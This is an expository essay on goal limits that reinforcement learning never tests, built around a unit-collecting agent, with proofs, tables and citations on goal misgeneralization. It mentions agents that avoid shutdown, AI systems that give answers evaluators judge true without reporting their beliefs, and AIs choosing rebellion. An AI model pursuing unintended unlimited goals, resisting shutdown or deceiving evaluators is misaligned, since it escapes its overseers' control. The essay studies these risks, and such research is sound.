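# Limits on an AI system's goals that training never tests

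## What does it mean for a limit on a goal never to bind in training?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a program scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. After enough training, the system often behaves as though it had a goal. Sometimes its developers intend that goal to have a limit, a level of some outcome beyond which more has no value or is forbidden. For instance, a system that orders stock for a warehouse should stop ordering when the shelves are full. The limit never binds in training if training never takes the system near it. The system then behaves and scores the same whether it has learned the intended limit, a far looser one or none, so the developers cannot tell from its training record which it has learned.

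### An agent that collects units

A simple example is an agent, a program that moves about a simulated room and collects units of some good. Training consists of many episodes, each in a new room that holds at most 40 units. For each unit it collects, the agent earns one point of reward, the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The agent is a neural network, and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, store a policy, which is a rule that turns situations into actions. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to raise the reward, and moves the weights a little that way. Eventually the agent collects every unit in each room it enters.

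The agent's learned goal is whatever its behaviour now aims at, which may differ from what the reward measured. If the agent collects n units, the outcome is worth min(n, 50) under one candidate goal, so units beyond 50 add nothing. Under another it is worth min(n, 1,000,000), and under a third it is worth n. The training range, meaning the outcomes the agent could reach during training, runs from 0 to 40 units. A limit of 50 is tight because it is just above this range, while a limit of one million is loose because it is far above it. All three formulas give n for every n in the training range.

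A limit binds when it changes what the agent does; otherwise it is slack. In a room with 40 units to collect, limits of 50 and of one million are both slack. A limit of 30 would bind, because the agent would leave ten units on the floor and forgo ten points, which the training algorithm could then correct. The training-compatible goals are those for which the behaviour seen in training would be the best behaviour. They include goals with a limit of 50, a limit of one million or no limit, but not a goal with a limit of 30.

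More data of the same kind does not narrow the choice, because even a billion further episodes in the same rooms would contain no outcome on which the candidates differ. The agent's limit is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. Which candidate is learned depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit the data equally well, such as a tendency towards simple functions.

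Writing the limit into the reward doesn't solve this problem if the agent never reaches the limit in training. Suppose the developers award one point per unit up to the fiftieth and nothing afterwards. In rooms of 40 units, the agent gets the same scores as it would without one, so the training data contains no evidence of the limit. If the agent later enters larger rooms and skilfully carries on past 50, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after correct feedback in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even when developers specify their goal perfectly.

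### Where the idea comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains an early statement of the general problem. It considers a trained network that itself searches for actions scoring well on some internal objective, called the mesa-objective to distinguish it from the base objective that the training algorithm uses. Under the heading "unidentifiability", the paper observes that a training environment may hold too little information to separate many different objectives, which makes the network more likely to acquire one that matches the base objective only in training. In one example, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching a door is also rewarded for reaching something red. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which of the two the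 agent had learned to seek.

Their example of a button and a lamp is less simple, and it shows what is unusual about an untested limit. Pressing the button turns on the lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that aims at button presses and one that aims at lamplight both press as often as they can. But the reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, so a learner sensitive to timing could in principle pick out the right objective. The unit collector's data contain no such clue, because neither its behaviour nor its rewards vary with the limit. A more attentive learner might therefore learn the lamp objective, but learning the limit would require different data or a bias that happens to favour it.

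Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a video-game agent that had always found its coin at the end of the level later ran past coins placed elsewhere. They had circulated the work in 2021 using the term "objective robustness failure", and took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* extended the definition to learning systems of any kind. Neither group tested a numerical cap like the 50 units, so their results support the general mechanism more firmly than this particular case.

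*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels of a game, where an intended goal and a proxy for it lead to different behavior, from "non-distinguishing" ones. Every room with 40 units or fewer is non-distinguishing for the unit collector's candidate goals. A room with 60 units distinguishes the tight limit from the others, but only a room with more than a million units distinguishes the loose limit from no limit.

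The idea of loose limits came up in passing in a forum thread titled *Why does AGI need a utility function*. One participant objected to worries about relentless maximisers on the grounds that "satisficing works fine", because an agent can pursue a goal until the result is good enough and then stop. The reply was that a satisficer content with controlling the Milky Way, and not the whole universe, would still be "plenty dangerous", and would look goal-directed in every context of everyday life because none of them comes close to satisfying it. Such an agent has a satiable goal, one that a finite amount of resources can fully meet. Its limit is real, but nobody watching it on Earth would see the limit bind. The reply concerned danger and outward appearance and did not mention training, but the point extends easily to training, since the episodes in which developers train and score a system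 also involve far less than a galaxy's resources.

### What a limit can restrict

"Limit" covers several arrangements that look alike in a room of 40 units and come apart in a room of 400.

A cap on how much is valued makes the agent indifferent to anything beyond the cap. If the cap is 50 units, an agent that has 50 has no reason to seek or avoid another. If its count is unreliable, it has a reason to gather some extra, because it loses value if it falls short but not if it overshoots.

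If the rule instead forbids going past 50, the fifty-first unit is a violation, and an agent with an unreliable count should stop early. Some designs penalise error in both directions. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a project summary, describes goals of the form "make the expected value of this variable equal to that target". An agent that aims to get as close as possible to a target of 50 will also clear every room that holds only 40 units, so a target can go untested in training just as a cap can.

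A limit in time or scope restricts when, where or on what tasks a goal applies, but doesn't cap the amount. "Collect units until step 1,000" permits a million units if the agent is fast enough. If every training episode ends at step 1,000, nothing in training distinguishes this goal from "collect units". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) is chiefly concerned with limits of this kind. It calls a goal "broadly-scoped" if it extends to long periods, large scales, many tasks or unprecedented situations, and suggests that a network might represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". This is a conjecture about inductive bias, which would favour goals without the restriction only if omitting it makes them simpler for the network to represent.

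If a limit never binds in training, the training doesn't determine whether the agent learns it, and this is equally true of a cap, a prohibition and a time limit. But developers should look for different behaviour in each case once the agent has passed the point where the limit applies, and a test designed for one limit can miss violations of another. For example, a test for a daily cap of 50 units would not catch an agent that violates a lifetime cap of 50 by stopping at 50 today and returning for 50 more tomorrow.

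### Why a limit stays slack

The agent may never exceed 40 units because the rooms hold no more. Shah and colleagues describe "fixed" features, which are aspects of the world that do not change during training and that a learned goal may come to depend on in unintended ways. They imagine an AI system that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where she prefers" led to the same bookings until the pandemic. They add that any training period has a great many such features, such as the absence of a major world war. The number of units in a room is a very simple fixed feature, and an unusual one because the developers, who built the rooms, know about it.

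Alternatively, the rooms may hold 400 units while the agent is too slow to gather more than 40 before the episode ends. The agent's skill then sets the boundary of the training range, without anyone having chosen it. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in Tree Gridworld, a small simulated forest where the agent was for some time so bad at chopping trees that restraint could not have increased its reward.

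The difference affects whether more training can test the limit. No amount of further training will test it in rooms that hold only 40 units. In rooms of 400, further training makes the agent faster, and at some point it passes 50. If the reward contains the limit of 50, the data from then on can distinguish the tight limit from the looser goals, though the agent will already have overshot in some episodes. If training stops just before that point, developers may then deploy the agent in rooms identical to the training rooms but give it more time or faster hardware, and so take it past an untested limit without changing its surroundings.

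### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows for the running example.

1. Throughout training, the agent's total stays between 0 and 40 units. (A fact about the training set-up.)
2. For totals between 0 and 40, a goal with a limit of 50, a goal with a limit of one million and a goal with no limit assign the same value to every outcome, so the same behaviour is best for all of them. (Mathematical.)
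3. The training objective scores only behaviour, and only behaviour that occurs in training. (True by construction of ordinary reinforcement learning.)
4. When more than 40 units come within reach, the trained agent goes on pursuing some goal competently. (A claim about learners.)

The learner's inductive bias and chance events such as the random starting values of the weights, rather than the training objective, therefore determine which of these goals the agent pursues above 40 units.

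Premise 2 needs no evidence from trained networks because its proof uses only the fact that the formulas agree over the training range. Hubinger and colleagues express premise 3 in a pair of equations. In the first, the training algorithm picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, that policy is the one that scores best on the mesa-objective those weights encode. The mesa-objective therefore affects the training score only through the policy. Changing a limit from 50 to one million leaves the score the same as long as the policy in the training rooms doesn't change.

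Two networks with different goals can behave alike in every training room and still receive different updates, because the gradient also depends on how each network's weights produce its behaviour. These different updates are one way an inductive bias can act, even though both networks score equally on the training objective.

Premise 4 is the one that most needs empirical support. A network that has never held more than 40 units might freeze or wander about at the forty-first, and then the question of its limit would have no interesting answer. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences that fail elsewhere. Second, there must be a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training but departs from it later.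 They consider both conditions easy to meet and neither sufficient. For the unit collector, premise 2 guarantees the proxy, so the open question is how well its skills carry over.

The conclusion gives no reason to expect an unlimited goal. Shah and colleagues likewise note that their framework shows the intended and unintended goals are both possible outcomes of training, but that inductive bias will usually make one much more likely in practice. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about AI motivations more broadly. When several motivations fit training about equally well, it leaves the outcome to what it calls "implicit priors", and it raises the possibility that circuitry training never uses will wither. A mechanism for stopping at 50 units, if one formed, would be an example of such circuitry.

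### What counts as a goal

A system's goal can have a limit without the network storing that limit as a number. Hubinger and colleagues assumed an explicit internal objective, but Shah and colleagues dropped that assumption. They define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal in a given setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there. Langosco and colleagues likewise use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that the agent appears to optimise. A participant in the thread on *Why does AGI need a utility function* similarly describes a utility function as an abstraction from an agent's choices that is only rarely a separable part of the system. Decision theorists use these functions, which rank outcomes numerically, to describe goals.

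A known weakness of inferring goals from behaviour is that it lets us attribute a goal to anything. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any policy perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 when the agent does what the policy dictates and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues note that, by this standard, a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues guard against this problem by counting a policy as goal-directed only if the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some reward predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is a device carrying out a fixed rule. An agent that gathers 200 units from an unfamiliar room by an efficient route easily passes this test, but one that jams at the forty-first unit probably does not.

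The same formalism shows that an observer can't tell from the training rooms whether the agent has the tight limit, the loose limit or no limit. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate goal after watching the agent is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would behave as observed. In rooms of 40 units, the observed behavior is equally probable under all three goals, so someone who starts out thinking the tight limit is twice as likely as no limit will still think so after a million episodes.

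On the behavioural reading, an agent in a room of 40 units has all three goals at once, because Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting and its behaviour there is consistent with each. The goals differ only in what the agent would do elsewhere. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that this difference matters because behaviour that is nearly or exactly the same in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For the unit collector, the goals first lead to different behaviour at the fifty-first unit.

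## Why do limited and unlimited goals receive the same training signal?

For the unit collector, there is a short proof that training cannot favour one limit over another. The proof has to separate the limit that a designer writes into the reward from any limit in the agent's learned goal. The first is a number in the program that scores the episodes, and the second would be somewhere in the network's weights.

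### The limit in the designer's reward

An agent that collects x units in an episode receives a reward of min(x, c), where c is the designer's limit. Every room holds at most 40 units, so x never exceeds 40. If c is 40 or more, the reward equals x in every possible episode, including those the agent never produces. The reward would also be x if the designer set no limit.

The learner uses these rewards to estimate a gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the standard formula, in which the gradient of the average reward is the average, over the episodes that the current policy produces, of

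R × [∇ log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂|s₂) + … ]

Here R is the episode's reward, and π(a₁|s₁) is the probability that the policy picks action a₁ in state s₁, the first state of the episode. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, so each term in the bracket is the direction to move the weights to make the action taken more probable. Multiplying by R makes this change larger for actions from high-scoring episodes. The probability of an episode also depends on the room's layout and on how the room responds to each action, but neither depends on the network's weights, so they drop out of the formula. The formula could therefore depend on c only through R, and R equals x for every c of at least 40.

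In practice, the learner averages over a small batch of episodes. Suppose a batch has two episodes, and the agent collects 38 units in one and 40 in the other. Many algorithms subtract a baseline such as the batch's average reward, which is 39 here, so the episodes count as −1 and +1. These numbers are the same whether the limit is 50, one million or absent. With a limit of 39, the rewards would be 38 and 39, and the episodes would count as −0.5 and +0.5. With a limit of 30, both episodes would earn 30 and count as 0, so this batch would not train the agent to collect more or fewer units.

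Suppose two designers train the same network from the same starting weights and with the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. One designer writes a limit of 50 and the other writes none. In the first batch, both agents enter the same rooms and take the same actions, because their policies and random numbers are the same. They earn the same rewards, so the learner computes the same gradient estimate and makes the same change to the weights. The second batch therefore also starts from identical weights. The same reasoning applies to every later batch, so the two runs end with identical weights.

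The same holds for more elaborate algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a version that trains a second set of weights to predict the future reward from each state. It uses that prediction as the baseline and scores each action only by the rewards that follow it. The updates to both sets of weights use only the visited states, the actions and the rewards, so the predictor's weights also come out the same. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update, has the same effect in both runs. If the designers use different seeds, their networks will usually differ, but both designers are equally likely to get an agent that stops at 50.

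The proof assumes that the limit affects training only through min(x, c). If the designer instead rewards the fraction of the limit achieved, min(x, c)/c, the reward for 40 units is 0.8 under a limit of 50 and 0.00004 under a limit of one million. The gradient estimates then differ by a factor of 20,000, although collecting everything is still the best behaviour in both cases. The runs can also diverge if the agent observes the value of c, for example on a display in the room.

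If the proof's assumptions hold, at least one of the two designers will be disappointed. In a room of 60 units, the same network that each of them trained may stop at 50, which is wrong for the designer who wanted no limit, or take all 60, which is wrong for the one who wanted a limit.

### A limit in the form of a rule

Instead of capping the reward, a designer can tell the learner to maximise x subject to the rule that x must not exceed c. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a common method, Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the rule into a penalty. The agent maximises

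x − λ(x − c)

where λ is a penalty weight that is never negative. While the agent learns to do well on this score, a slower process raises λ until the agent obeys the rule. In the standard template, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) sets out, the update after each batch is

new λ = max(0, λ + η(x − c))

where η is a small step size and x is now the batch average.

Suppose λ starts at zero and c is at least 40. Then x − c is never positive, so each update adds zero or a negative number to λ, and taking the maximum with zero keeps λ at zero after every batch. The agent's score is therefore always x, and by the same argument from identical seeds as before, the final weights are the same for every c of at least 40.

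A limit of 30 gives a different result. If η is 0.01 and the agent collects 40 units, it exceeds the limit by ten, so λ rises by 0.1 per batch. Each unit adds 1 − λ to the score, so after eleven such batches each unit lowers the score, and the agent starts to leave units behind.

The theory of constrained optimisation also predicts a penalty weight of zero for a slack limit. At an optimum, each constraint either binds or has a multiplier (the theory's name for a penalty weight) of zero, a condition called complementary slackness. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) relies on this condition in automated driving. It learns a separate multiplier for each situation and treats a value of zero as a sign that the situation is safe and the constraint inactive. A companion condition, stationarity, appears in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in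 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and requires the constraints' penalties to exactly balance the gain from pushing the objective further.

The unit collector has two constraints, the designer's limit (x ≤ c), with multiplier λ, and the contents of the room (x ≤ 40), with multiplier μ. Each multiplier measures how much the agent would gain if that constraint were loosened by one unit. Each unit collected is worth one point, so stationarity requires λ + μ = 1. If c is 30, the agent can collect at most 30 units, so λ = 1 and μ = 0. If c is 50, the agent can collect at most 40 units and the limit is slack, so λ = 0 and μ = 1. Raising the limit from 50 to 51 would gain the agent nothing, because the room holds only 40 units. If c is exactly 40, both constraints bind and any split that adds up to one satisfies the conditions, but an algorithm that starts λ at zero will leave it there.

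Some designers use a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. *CSPO* (2026) gives its general form as a coefficient times a function that equals zero whenever the agent obeys the constraint. The size of the coefficient then makes no difference to the unit collector, which would never lose points even if the penalty were a million points for each unit above 50.

The proof for an adjustable penalty requires λ to start at zero, but some algorithms start it higher. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for a model's failures, points out that the multiplier λ falls gradually while the constraint holds, because its gradient is the amount of slack. If λ starts at 0.5 and η is 0.001, a limit of one million brings λ to zero after one batch, while a limit of 50 may take up to 50 batches. During those batches each unit adds less than one point to the score, so the two runs will end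 with somewhat different weights. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier, so the multiplier stays positive and can only approach zero.

The training signal also depends on how often the penalty changes. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) simulated a mobile network whose base stations have energy budgets. They compared multipliers that change between episodes with "virtual queues", which adjust the penalty at every time step. For the unit collector, a per-step method might compare each step's collection with an equal share of the limit. An agent that gathered its 40 units early in the episode would then exceed the per-step share of a limit of 50 but not of a limit of one million, so it would be penalized only under the lower limit.

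In these cases the designer's limit does affect the weights, but it probably doesn't teach the agent to stop at 50. When λ is between zero and one, collecting everything is still the best behaviour, and the fifty-first unit affects the score in the same way as the fiftieth. A per-step penalty would teach the agent to spread its collecting over the episode rather than to stop at 50. Jeong and colleagues also did not trust learned penalties to enforce their budgets, so they added a separate mechanism that blocks any action that would exceed a budget.

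### The limit in the learned goal

Whatever reward function the designer wrote, the trained network may contain something that would make the agent stop at a certain number of units. Suppose a weight w affects the agent's behaviour only when it holds more than 40 units, and it never holds that many during training. Every term in the gradient formula concerns an action the agent took in a state it visited, and a small change in w doesn't alter the probability of any of those actions. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero in every episode, not only on average, however large the rewards are.

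Suppose the network stores a number m and stops collecting when its count reaches m. The reward leaves m unchanged whether it starts at 50 or one million. This holds only if the threshold is sharp, because a goal that saturates gradually could affect behaviour below 40.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a much simpler learner. The learner is a controller that steers a system whose state is a list of numbers, and its output is a linear function of that list. It initially outputs zero for every state, and training uses too few starting states to single out one best controller. The paper shows that every gradient is built from states the system visits during training, so the controller's output stays at zero for any state at right angles to all of those, however long training lasts.

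The result depends on which states the system visits, not only on where it starts. In another example, the system passes through every direction from a single starting state, and the trained controller then performs well from starting states that were not in its training. With five dimensions and 40 steps per episode, the paper's bound limits the controller's error to about 3% of the error of one that does not extrapolate at all. The unit collector can't benefit in this way, because no sequence of actions in a room of 40 units lets it collect a forty-first.

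*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about honesty. It compares an agent that reports what it believes with an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are right about every training question, both agents get the same perfect score. The paper shows that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce the honest agent, and the argument about the limit of 50 likewise does not establish how often training would produce an agent with that limit.

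### Why the weights can still move

Equal rewards do not guarantee equal changes to the weights, because the gradient also depends on how each network produces its behaviour.

Two hypothetical agents pick up each unit within reach with a probability of 99.3% (log-odds u = 5) and stop once they hold 50 units. The first agent stores its stopping point as a separate number, m = 50. The second stores only u, and stops when its count reaches ten times u. At first, the two agents behave identically in every room. Both sometimes miss a unit, so the gradient raises u. When u reaches 6, the first agent still stops at 50, but the second stops at 60.

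This pair is contrived, but real networks share weights between situations, and most of the weights that guide the agent at 30 units probably also affect what it does at 60. The reward changes those weights because of their effects at 30. Any change in behavior at 60 is a side effect that depends on the architecture and on the solution the network has already begun to form.

Weight decay can move weights that get no gradient from the reward. Suppose each update shrinks every weight by 0.01%. A stored stopping point of m = 50 will fall to 40 after about 2,230 updates. If it fell further, the agent would leave units behind and lose reward, so the gradient can hold it near 40 if the threshold is smooth enough for a gradient to act on. In this network, weight decay therefore produces the lowest limit that loses no reward in the training rooms.

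The same weight decay can remove the limit in a network that encodes it differently. Suppose the agent's log-odds of picking up a unit are 5, and that on reaching 50 units it subtracts a "brake" of 10, which leaves it with less than a 1% chance of taking another. The reward maintains the 5, which the agent uses in every room, but has no effect on the brake. After about 6,930 updates the brake has halved, and the agent has a 50% chance of taking the fifty-first unit. Further decay removes the limit almost entirely. Redwood Research's suggestion that unused circuitry might wither fits this second network but not the first.

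Randomness from sampling episodes does not move m, because the gradient with respect to m is zero in every episode. But if the training method adds noise to the weights themselves, m can drift unpredictably to any value above 40 without affecting the reward. An extra term in the training objective can also determine the value of m. Razin and colleagues had to leave out any penalty on large control signals, because such a penalty may leave only one best controller, and so no ambiguity to study.

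These are all forms of inductive bias, and none conflicts with the proof about identical runs. Two designers who use the same network, seed and weight decay will see the same drift in m or in the brake, even if they wrote different limits.

### Training-compatible goals defined

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, gave a formal definition of the goals that training leaves open. They represent a goal as a reward vector θ, which assigns a reward to each of a finite number of states. The states that the agent visited in training form the set S_train, and the rest form S_ood, for "out of distribution". The training-compatible goal set, G_T, then consists of every θ that meets the following condition:

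In every state in S_train, the trained agent takes the action with the highest expected reward according to θ.

For the unit collector, suppose each state records the room's layout, the agent's position, how many units it holds and whether it has just picked one up. A goal with limit c assigns one point to each state in which the agent has just picked up its nth unit, if n is at most c, and nothing to the other states. In S_train, n never exceeds 40, so all goals with c of at least 40 assign the same rewards there. No visited state leads to a forty-first unit, so the expected rewards are also equal. If the agent's behaviour is optimal for one of these goals, it is optimal for all of them, and they all belong to G_T.

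G_T also contains much stranger goals. A goal could assign a million points, or minus a million, to the forty-first unit without changing what is best in a room of 40 units. Krakovna and Kramar observe that reshuffling a goal's rewards among the unvisited states in any way gives another goal in G_T.

That observation needs a qualification if the agent could have reached some of the unvisited states. Suppose the rooms hold 400 units and the agent collects only 40 because it takes poor routes. If a goal assigned a million points to the forty-first unit, a quicker route would be much better than the agent's, and the goal would no longer be in G_T. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reachable states from unreachable ones. When one observes an optimal policy, the rewards of reachable states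 it does not visit can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily. In rooms that hold only 40 units, no policy can reach a forty-first, so the reshuffling claim holds without qualification.

The definition also allows ties, so G_T can include a limit of 30. An agent that places no value on units beyond the thirtieth neither gains nor loses by collecting them, so taking all 40 is one of its best options. G_T excludes a limit of 30 only if the agent has some reason to stop, such as a rule against holding more than 30 or a small penalty for each step it takes. If the penalty is small enough, an agent whose limit is 40 or more will still collect everything.

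A goal in G_T is not necessarily likely to be learned. Krakovna and Kramar assume for simplicity that training picks a member of G_T uniformly at random, and they use this assumption in a theorem about agents that avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that formal arguments of this type need substantial additional assumptions and evidence. The definition of G_T does not depend on the uniform assumption, so it is compatible with any view about which goals a learner is more likely to learn.

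### What an observer can infer

An observer can express such a view as a probability for each goal. Suppose that before watching the agent, the observer gives 10% to a limit of 30, 20% to a limit of 50, 30% to a limit of one million and 40% to no limit. The observer then sees the agent take all 40 units in a room. Assume an agent with a limit of 30 would have stopped at 30, and the others would certainly have taken all 40.

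| Limit | Probability before | Chance of taking all 40 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | 22.2% |
| One million | 30% | 1 | 33.3% |
| None | 40% | 1 | 44.4% |

The three surviving probabilities add up to 0.9 before the update, so Bayes' rule divides each by 0.9. The rise from 40% to 44.4% is not evidence for an unlimited goal over a limit of 50, because both probabilities grew by the same factor. Further episodes of the same kind leave the three probabilities unchanged, because the observer then multiplies and divides each of them by 1.

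Allowing for mistakes makes little difference. Suppose an agent with a limit of 30 takes all 40 units by accident 1% of the time, and the other three agents succeed in taking them 95% of the time. After one episode, the probability that the agent has a limit of 30 is about 0.1%, and further episodes soon make it negligible. The relative probabilities of the other three don't change.

An observer who is unsure of the agent's beliefs has more possibilities to consider. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguous goals to an agent's world model, its internal picture of how its surroundings work. For example, an agent with a limit of 30 that undercounts its units by a quarter would take all 40 and believe it held 30. The observer can rule out a limit of 30 only by assuming that the agent counts correctly.

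The table can also serve as a rough model of training. The initial probabilities stand for the learner's inductive bias, and the reward rules out goals that do badly. But gradient-based training does not literally follow Bayes' rule. Rewards for collecting the first 40 units loosened the limit in the agent that stops at ten times u, so the proportions of tight, loose and unlimited goals across many training runs could shift as training continues. That shift would come from how the networks encode their goals, since all three kinds of goal would receive the same rewards.

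Skalse and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. They study reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from evidence such as demonstrations or human judgements. Even if the algorithm sees every possible episode with its exact total reward, it can determine the reward function only up to a "mask of unreachable transitions", meaning that the rewards for steps that can never occur may take any values. Picking up a forty-first unit is one of these steps. (How the reward is spread over an episode is also ambiguous, but this doesn't affect the totals.) The rewards for unreachable steps also remain undetermined if the algorithm learns from comparisons between pairs of episodes, or from preferences between gambles over episodes.

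Skalse and colleagues expect the result to depend mostly on inductive bias if the algorithm's reward function is later used in an environment with very different reachable states. They suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. If the observer in the table then saw the agent take all 60 units in a larger room, the probability of a one-million limit would rise to 42.9% and the probability of no limit to 57.1%, the same three-to-four ratio as at the start.

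## When can training reveal a limit that is never reached?

A room of 60 units is the most direct test of a limit of 50, but a limit can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent never holds more than 40 units. The argument that all goals with limits above 40 earn the same reward relies on the assumptions that each goal values every unit fully up to its limit and that the agent never has a reason to consider totals above 40. If either assumption is false, agents with different limits may act differently in the training rooms, and training can then favour some of them over others.

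### Value that fades gradually

Under the goal min(n, 50), the fiftieth unit is worth as much as the first. Other goals lose interest gradually. A simple formula for the value of x units is

k(1 − e^(−x/k))

where k is the most value the agent can ever get and e is about 2.718. The first unit is worth about one point, and an agent that already holds x units values the next at about e^(−x/k) points. If units are free, an agent with any k takes all 40, because each unit still adds something.

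Training can reveal some limits if the agent loses 0.95 points for each unit it takes, perhaps in battery charge. The agent then stops when e^(−x/k) falls to 0.95, which happens at x = 0.0513k. If units are divisible, an agent with k = 100 stops at 5.1 units and one with k = 500 stops at 25.6. An agent with k = 1,000 would stop at 51.3, so it takes all 40, like an agent without a limit. Only agents with a k below about 780 stop before taking all 40.

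This difference can affect training. If the designer's reward follows the same formula with k = 100, minus the cost, an agent that takes all 40 units gets a reward of about −5.0, while one that stops at 5.1 gets 0.13. If the designer's reward has no limit, the agent that takes all 40 gets 2 and the one that stops at 5.1 gets only 0.26.

A higher price can expose looser limits, but the difference in reward soon becomes tiny. An agent with k = 1,000,000 values its fortieth unit at 0.99996 points, so a price of 0.99997 would make it stop at 30. If the designer's reward had this k, an agent that took all 40 would earn only 0.00005 points less than one that stopped at 30. Random variation between episodes would easily hide such a small difference.

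Even a clear result depends on an assumption about how the curve continues. A goal could follow the k = 100 curve for the first 40 units and then give 0.67 points for every further unit, without end. In rooms of 40 units, an agent with this unlimited goal behaves like one with k = 100 at every price. The stopping point depends only on the shape of the goal between 0 and 40 units, so inferring a limit from it is extrapolation.

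### Gambles

Suppose the agent can choose either 10 units for sure or a 1% chance of 5,000 units and a 99% chance of nothing. The table gives the average value of each option.

| Limit | 10 units for sure | 1% chance of 5,000 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.5 | Sure 10 |
| One million | 10 | 50 | Gamble |
| None | 10 | 50 | Gamble |

The preference switches at a limit of 1,000, where both options are worth 10. It would switch at 100 if the chance of the prize were 10%, and at 4,000 if the chance were 0.25%, so a series of offers with different chances could locate any limit between 10 and 5,000. Gambles can also reveal some gradual limits that the price of 0.95 did not. An agent with k = 1,000 narrowly prefers the sure 10, which it values at 9.95 points, to the gamble, which it values at 9.93.

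A choice can reveal a limit only if at least one possible outcome exceeds that limit. A gamble with a prize of 5,000 cannot distinguish a limit of one million from no limit, because both goals assign the same value to every total up to 5,000. A choice between a sure 10 units and a one-in-200,000 chance of five million can distinguish them. The gamble is worth 5 points with the limit and 25 without it, so only the unlimited agent would prefer it to the sure 10.

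The agent's choices can reveal information about its limit even if it never wins. It has a 37% chance of winning none of 100 gambles, in which case its total never exceeds 40, but its choices still depend on its limit. The argument's first premise, that the total stays between 0 and 40 throughout training, is therefore too weak. It should be that totals above 40 are neither possible nor believed possible by the agent. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that believes in a prize may gamble for it even if the prize doesn't exist. If larger totals are possible, an agent that doesn't believe in them may still reach them by chance while exploring, and its reward will then depend on the designer's limit.

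What the agent learns from these offers depends on how the designer scores them. If the prize is real and the reward stops at 50, gambling earns 0.5 points on average and the sure option earns 10, so training favours the choice that suits a limit of 50. If the prize is fictitious, gambling earns nothing, whatever limit the reward has. The agent then learns to take the sure 10, but perhaps only because it has learned that the offers are fake. The designer can avoid awarding prizes by scoring the choice itself, for example by giving one point for taking the sure option.

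As a safety measure, *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, it would often prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of a successful rebellion. The choice of $40 is compatible with any sharp limit below $80 and with any gradual one whose k is below about $120, so it reveals little about the form of the goal.

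The rule about the largest stake is a serious obstacle to this proposal. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train systems only on low-stakes gambles, but the protection must hold when the stakes are astronomically high. A system with a limit of one million dollars and a system with no limit would make the same choices in every gamble for hundreds of dollars.

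Choices between gambles also depend on whether the agent believes the offer. If an unlimited agent thinks the offer of 5,000 units is less than 20% likely to be genuine, it will take the sure 10, just as an agent with a limit of 50 would. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered bets to language models but could not establish whether they treated the stakes as real. Attaching consequences to the bets changed some models' choices. Opus 5 and Kimi, for example, became more cautious when they bet on behalf of themselves or another AI. In all six comparisons where the type of stake made a difference, models were more cautious when the stake was steering, a direct alteration of a model's behaviour, than when it was GPU cores. An observer could therefore infer quite different limits for the same model from different bets.

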